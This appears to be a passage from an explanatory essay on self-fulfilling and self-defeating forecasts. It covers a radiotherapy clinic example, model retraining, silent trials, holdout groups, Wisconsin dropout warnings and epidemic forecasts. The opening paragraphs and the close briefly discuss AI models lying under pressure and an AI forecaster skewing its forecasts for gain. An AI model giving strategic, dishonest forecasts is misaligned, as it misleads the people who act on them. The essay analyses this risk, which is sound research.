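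Developers can't assume that a model will try to be honest, or to look honest, either. Models learn from text by people who mostly disapprove of lying, and developers train them further to be truthful, so a model may act as if it dislikes lying too. But that text also contains flattery and self-serving excuses. Ren and colleagues found that models trained with more computation were, if anything, less honest under pressure, which suggests that developers shouldn't expect this tendency to grow by itself as models improve.

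Unpaid people think less, which made the inflation forecasts worse, but they also have little reason to make the effort to invent a lie. A model doesn't get bored, and there is no reason to expect a lack of pay to reduce its effort. A strategic report may also be nearly as easy for it to produce as an honest one.

Habit is the human motive for honesty with the most plausible counterpart in a model. Most people answer a plain question truthfully without considering what they could gain by lying, and training on scored forecasts could leave a model with a similar routine. But people form the habit in conversations where others often act on what they say, while a model trained only on questions about past events would have formed it when nobody acted on its answers.

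## Forecasts in use in hospitals, schools and public life

Hospitals and schools use statistical forecasts, some of which change the outcomes they describe. Developers fit most of these systems to past records, and the systems then give each new patient or pupil a probability based on those records. They don't choose their forecasts to gain a score, so their failures are evidence of how a forecast's influence affects outcomes and training data, not of dishonest intent.

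Acting on a forecast can prevent the outcome it predicts or help cause it. In *When Predictions Shape Reality*, Fybish and Susnjak (2025) contrast two kinds of hospital forecast. If a model rates a patient at high risk of returning to hospital soon after discharge, staff may arrange extra follow-up care that prevents the return, and the forecast turns out wrong because it was useful. If a model rates a patient at high risk of dying, doctors may withdraw life-saving treatment. The patient then dies, and the forecast looks right even if the patient could have lived with treatment.

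### Accurate forecasts that harm patients

*When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical cancer clinic where a forecast harms patients and appears more accurate as a result. The clinic gives radiotherapy to all its patients with end-stage cancer, but because the treatment has side effects, it decides to reserve it for those likely to live longest. Researchers build a model that forecasts six-month survival from how fast the tumour is growing. Patients with fast-growing tumours die sooner, so the clinic stops treating them. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the clinic is withholding the treatment from the patients it would help.

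Suppose that half the patients have each kind of tumour and radiotherapy does nothing for the slow-growing kind. Invented survival rates can illustrate what the clinic would see.

| | Survival, slow-growing | Survival, fast-growing | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the model (everyone treated) | 60% | 40% | 0.60 |
| After the model (only slow-growing treated) | 60% | 25% | 0.68 |

The AUC is a common measure of how well forecasts separate patients who survive from those who die. It is the chance that a randomly chosen survivor had a higher predicted chance of survival than a randomly chosen patient who died, with ties counting as half. Here it rises because the patients with the worse forecasts now do even worse. A clinic that monitored only the AUC would conclude the model was working well.

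A hospital might also make the opposite mistake and withdraw a model for poor performance when its forecasts were helping doctors prevent heart attacks. Suppose that doctors start giving cholesterol-lowering drugs to the half of patients with a high forecast risk of a heart attack, and that this cuts their risk from 30% to 20%, while the other half stay at 10%. The model's AUC falls from 0.66 to 0.60 because the two groups' risks are now closer together.

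Van Amsterdam and colleagues analyse a simple setting with two groups of patients and one treatment that either everyone or nobody received before. In that setting, what a rise in the AUC means depends on both the old treatment policy and the new one.

| Who gets treatment under the new policy | If everyone got it before | If nobody got it before |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with good forecasts | A rise means harm | A rise means benefit |
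| Patients with bad forecasts | A rise means benefit | A rise means harm |

A fall means the reverse in each case. In simulations with ordinary treatment effects, some harmful policies raised the AUC by more than 0.1. So the problem doesn't require extreme conditions, but the simulations don't measure how many hospitals have it.

Checking calibration would reveal that something had changed at the clinic, since the model would still forecast 40% survival for patients who now survive 25% of the time. In the same simple setting, van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that a model calibrated both before and after its introduction can't have changed any treatment that affected outcomes. A hospital should therefore expect a useful model to lose its calibration. The direction of the error suggests whether the model helped or harmed patients, although a change in the patients or in their other care could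 produce the same error.

Doctors use prognostic scores in small-cell lung cancer partly to avoid treating patients whose outlook is poor. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* describes a possible rule that denies artificial lung support to anyone whose forecast chance of survival is below 10%. If the rule excluded patients who had received stem-cell transplants, their survival could get worse, and doctors might never discover that better equipment had made lung support worthwhile for them.

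A forecast can keep people from learning whether it was right even when it doesn't change the outcome. *The self-fulfilling prophecy in medicine* distinguishes prophecies that change the outcome from those that change only how it happens. If doctors withdraw treatment because of a forecast of death, and the patient would have died anyway, the forecast was correct, but the death looks the same as one the forecast caused.

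### Retraining on a forecast's own effects

The clinic might refit the model to recent patients to correct the calibration error. The new model would forecast 25% survival for fast-growing tumours, the clinic would go on withholding radiotherapy, and 25% of those patients would survive. The forecast would be a fixed point, and its expected squared penalty would fall from 0.24 to 0.1875 without any score-seeking by the model. The patients would still be worse off than before the clinic had a model.

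Liley, Emerson and colleagues (2020), in *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias*, study what happens when developers keep replacing a model with one fitted to the latest data. Suppose a model that predicts emergency hospital admissions gives higher scores to patients on a drug that raises their risk. Doctors see the high scores and take patients off the drug, so fewer of them need emergency care. Developers then fit the next version to records that pair the patients' original prescriptions with these improved outcomes. That version underestimates the drug's danger, and doctors who rely on it may leave patients on the drug.

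If doctors always intervene more strongly when the score is higher, repeatedly refitting the model can have two outcomes. If their response is mild, the scores settle on a value that already accounts for the treatment they prompt, which is the performative stability described earlier. If their response is strong, the scores can swing back and forth forever. For example, a score of 40% might lead doctors to treat a group of patients and cut their risk to 5%. The refitted model would score similar patients at 5%, so doctors would leave them untreated, and their risk would return to 40%.

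A forecast that settles at a stable value isn't necessarily better. Suppose a patient's risk is 50% without treatment and 10% with full treatment. A stable score might be 30%, because a doctor who sees that score gives only partial treatment, which brings the risk to 30%. The score is accurate, but the doctor needed to know that the risk without treatment was 50%.

Liley and colleagues also prove that a better-fitting method can appear to perform worse once people act on the scores. A hospital that compared the old and new methods on its own records might then keep the old one, even though it is worse.

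Human decisions can distort the records before any model exists. Zezulka and Genin, in *Prediction, Performativity, and Potential Outcomes*, discuss a case based on a study of pneumonia patients in Pittsburgh, in which a history of asthma lowered the forecast risk of death. This happened because doctors had been sending patients with asthma straight to intensive care, where they did well. A hospital that admitted only patients with a high forecast risk would have sent them home, and many more of them might have died. The forecast was right about patients who received the usual care, but doctors deciding whether to give that care needed conditional forecasts of what would happen with admission and without it.

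### Silent trials and held-out groups

Hospitals can avoid some of this damage with a silent trial, in which they run a model on current patients but hide the results from everyone who treats them. Researchers later compare the forecasts with what happened. Because nobody treating the patients saw the forecasts, the forecasts can't have changed the outcomes.

A silent trial tests whether a model is accurate under existing care, not what will happen when doctors see its forecasts. The radiotherapy model would pass, because its forecasts of 60% and 40% would be exactly right while the clinic was still treating everyone. The harm would begin only when the clinic acted on them. Once a model goes live, the silent trial also stops producing data unaffected by the forecasts.

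To learn how patients fare when no forecast has influenced their care, the hospital randomly selects a held-out group and treats them without the model's help. It then fits the next version of the model to their outcomes. The counterfactual oracle relies on the same separation, since it earns rewards only for answers nobody reads. That rule is meant to remove the oracle's motive to influence events through its answers, a motive the hospital's model doesn't have.

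In *Holdout sets for safe predictive model updating*, Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues (2022) work out how large such a group should be. Too small a group makes the next version inaccurate for everyone, while too large a group leaves too many patients without a useful score. Their example is a score for the risk of pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy that aspirin can help prevent. They consider a population with 80,000 pregnancies a year and a score that researchers refit every five years, so each version covers about 400,000 pregnancies. Using published figures and simulated patient data, they estimate the best size at 10,271 pregnancies, about 2.6% of the total (90% confidence interval 8,103 to 12,438). A second method that makes fewer assumptions gave 13,313.

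The women in that group would receive ordinary care, including aspirin if their doctors advised it, but the aspirin would go less reliably to those who needed it. The paper's figures imply roughly 15 to 30 extra cases of pre-eclampsia among them over five years, compared with about 8,170 cases in the whole population. That is a small number for a public health service, but each case is a serious illness that using the existing score might have prevented.

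Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues argue that refusing to hold anyone out can be worse, because the score then becomes less accurate as the population changes. They prove this under assumptions that include steady change in the true risks and a direct link between a score's accuracy and its benefit. They accept that denying the score to even one patient would be unacceptable in some settings, which must then use a less accurate score. Holding patients out is easier to justify in large populations, because the best size for the held-out group grows more slowly than the population. A hospital that is unsure of the right size should choose a group that is slightly too large, because the harm grows faster when the group is too small.

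The forecast must also not influence the held-out group indirectly. Doctors who see the scores of most patients may learn which features produce a high score and look for them in the held-out patients too. One remedy is to have different doctors treat the two groups.

Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues conclude that patients who received a score but no treatment can't replace a held-out group. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* suggests giving less statistical weight to outcomes that earlier decisions influenced, and using cases in which doctors treated patients despite a poor forecast. This withholds nothing from anyone, but it leaves less data to learn from. Doctors also don't choose these cases at random. They may have persisted with a patient who looked stronger than the forecast suggested, and that patient's survival would be weak evidence about the others.

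Training a model on clean data doesn't establish that using it helps patients. To test that, van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend a trial that randomly gives only some doctors access to the model, then compares how the two groups' patients fare. In the radiotherapy example, such a trial would reveal the harm that the silent trial and the AUC did not reveal.

### Wisconsin's dropout warnings

Officials in Wisconsin ran a forecasting system for years without clear evidence that it changed anything. The state's Dropout Early Warning System, launched in 2012, uses more than 40 facts about each middle-school pupil and their school to estimate the pupil's chance of finishing high school on time. It also labels each pupil's risk of dropping out as low, moderate or high. The state recommends, but doesn't require, that schools attend to high-risk pupils first.

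In *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools*, Perdomo, Britton and colleagues (2023) followed about 215,000 pupils who received scores in eighth grade, at around age 13. The risk labels predicted graduation well. About 97% of low-risk pupils graduated on time, compared with 83% of moderate-risk pupils and just under 70% of high-risk pupils.

The scores underestimated pupils' chances of graduating. White pupils with a score of about 35% graduated about 80% of the time. Successful warnings can create a gap between forecast and outcome, as when follow-up care prevents a predicted return to hospital, but this gap is 45 percentage points, far larger than any effect that the study found plausible.

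Perdomo and colleagues estimated the label's effect on graduation with a regression discontinuity design, which compares pupils just above and just below a cutoff. The system adds a small margin, usually about three points, to a pupil's score and assigns the high-risk label if the result is below 78.5%. Pupils close to the cutoff are nearly identical, but schools see different labels for those on either side, so any jump in graduation there should come from the label.

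| Change of label | Estimated effect on graduation | 95% interval | Pupils near the cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low to moderate risk | +2.2 points | −2.7 to +7.1 | 2,746 |
| Moderate to high risk | +4.8 points | −2.0 to +11.6 | 1,888 |

Both estimates suggest that the warnings helped prevent what they forecast, but both intervals include zero, so the labels may have had no effect. Because so few pupils were near the line, the study could reliably detect an effect of the high-risk label only if it raised graduation by about seven points or more. Even if the label raised graduation by the estimated 4.8 points for every high-risk pupil, about 11% of the total, the statewide graduation rate would rise by only about half a point.

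The result also doesn't show whether schools ignored the forecasts or acted on them to little effect. About two-thirds of districts logged in to the system in a typical year between 2018 and 2021, and the estimates cover only districts that did so at least once a year. Logins don't show whether staff then helped a pupil, and *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) notes that nobody systematically recorded what schools did in response to the scores. The data therefore can't distinguish a staff member who only read a list from one who arranged months of tutoring that failed.

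Randomised trials of similar systems had found little more. In one, the US Department of Education assigned about half of 73 schools to use early warnings. Perdomo and colleagues report that after a year, those schools had slightly less chronic absence but no fewer suspensions or low grade averages. *Unpacking the "Black Box" of AI in Education* (2023) describes the same trial more favourably, citing evidence of fewer course failures as well. A year was too short to learn whether more pupils graduated.

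Part of the trouble may be that schools didn't need the forecasts to find the pupils at risk. Perdomo and colleagues trained one model on all the available facts and another only on facts about schools and districts. Among the 11% of pupils rated most at risk, the on-time graduation rate was 61% for the first model and 68% for the second. Both rates left plenty of room for improvement. Schools lacked a reliable way to help those pupils, and a more accurate or more honest forecast wouldn't have given them one.

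### Forecasts that a whole population hears

Public employment offices also use forecasts of which newly unemployed people will stay out of work for a long time to decide who gets help. Some officials want to deny the highest-risk people places on the best training courses because they think these people won't benefit. In Swiss records, Zezulka and Genin found that high-risk workers had been less likely to get places on the most effective courses, although they stood to gain the most from them. Excluding these workers would help make the forecasts of long-term unemployment come true. Zezulka and Genin also estimated that favouring high-risk workers would narrow the gap in job prospects between men and women without increasing long-term unemployment overall.

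An epidemic forecast reaches everyone at once, and the precautions it prompts may prevent the rise it predicts. Some Covid-19 forecasters responded by limiting how far ahead they looked. Boeken and colleagues cite a 2021 project led by Bracher that kept to "brief time horizons", over which unforeseen changes in public health measures should have little effect. Cases in the coming week or two depend mostly on infections that have already happened, so the forecast can do little to change them. But a short-range forecast also gives officials less time to prepare.

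This case illustrates how a public forecast could make itself wrong by changing people's behaviour, but it doesn't show how much behaviour changed. That is much harder to measure here than in Wisconsin, where nearly identical pupils received different labels. When a whole country hears the same forecast, there is no comparison group. Comparing behaviour before and after the announcement is unreliable, because the rising case numbers behind the forecast also frighten people, and new rules may arrive in the same week.

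Researchers could show different forecasts to randomly chosen people and ask what they would do. That would measure how people react on their own, but not reactions that depend on everyone else having heard the forecast too, as in a bank run. Without a better measurement, we can't reliably estimate the influence slope of an epidemic forecast or how much an AI forecaster could gain by skewing it.
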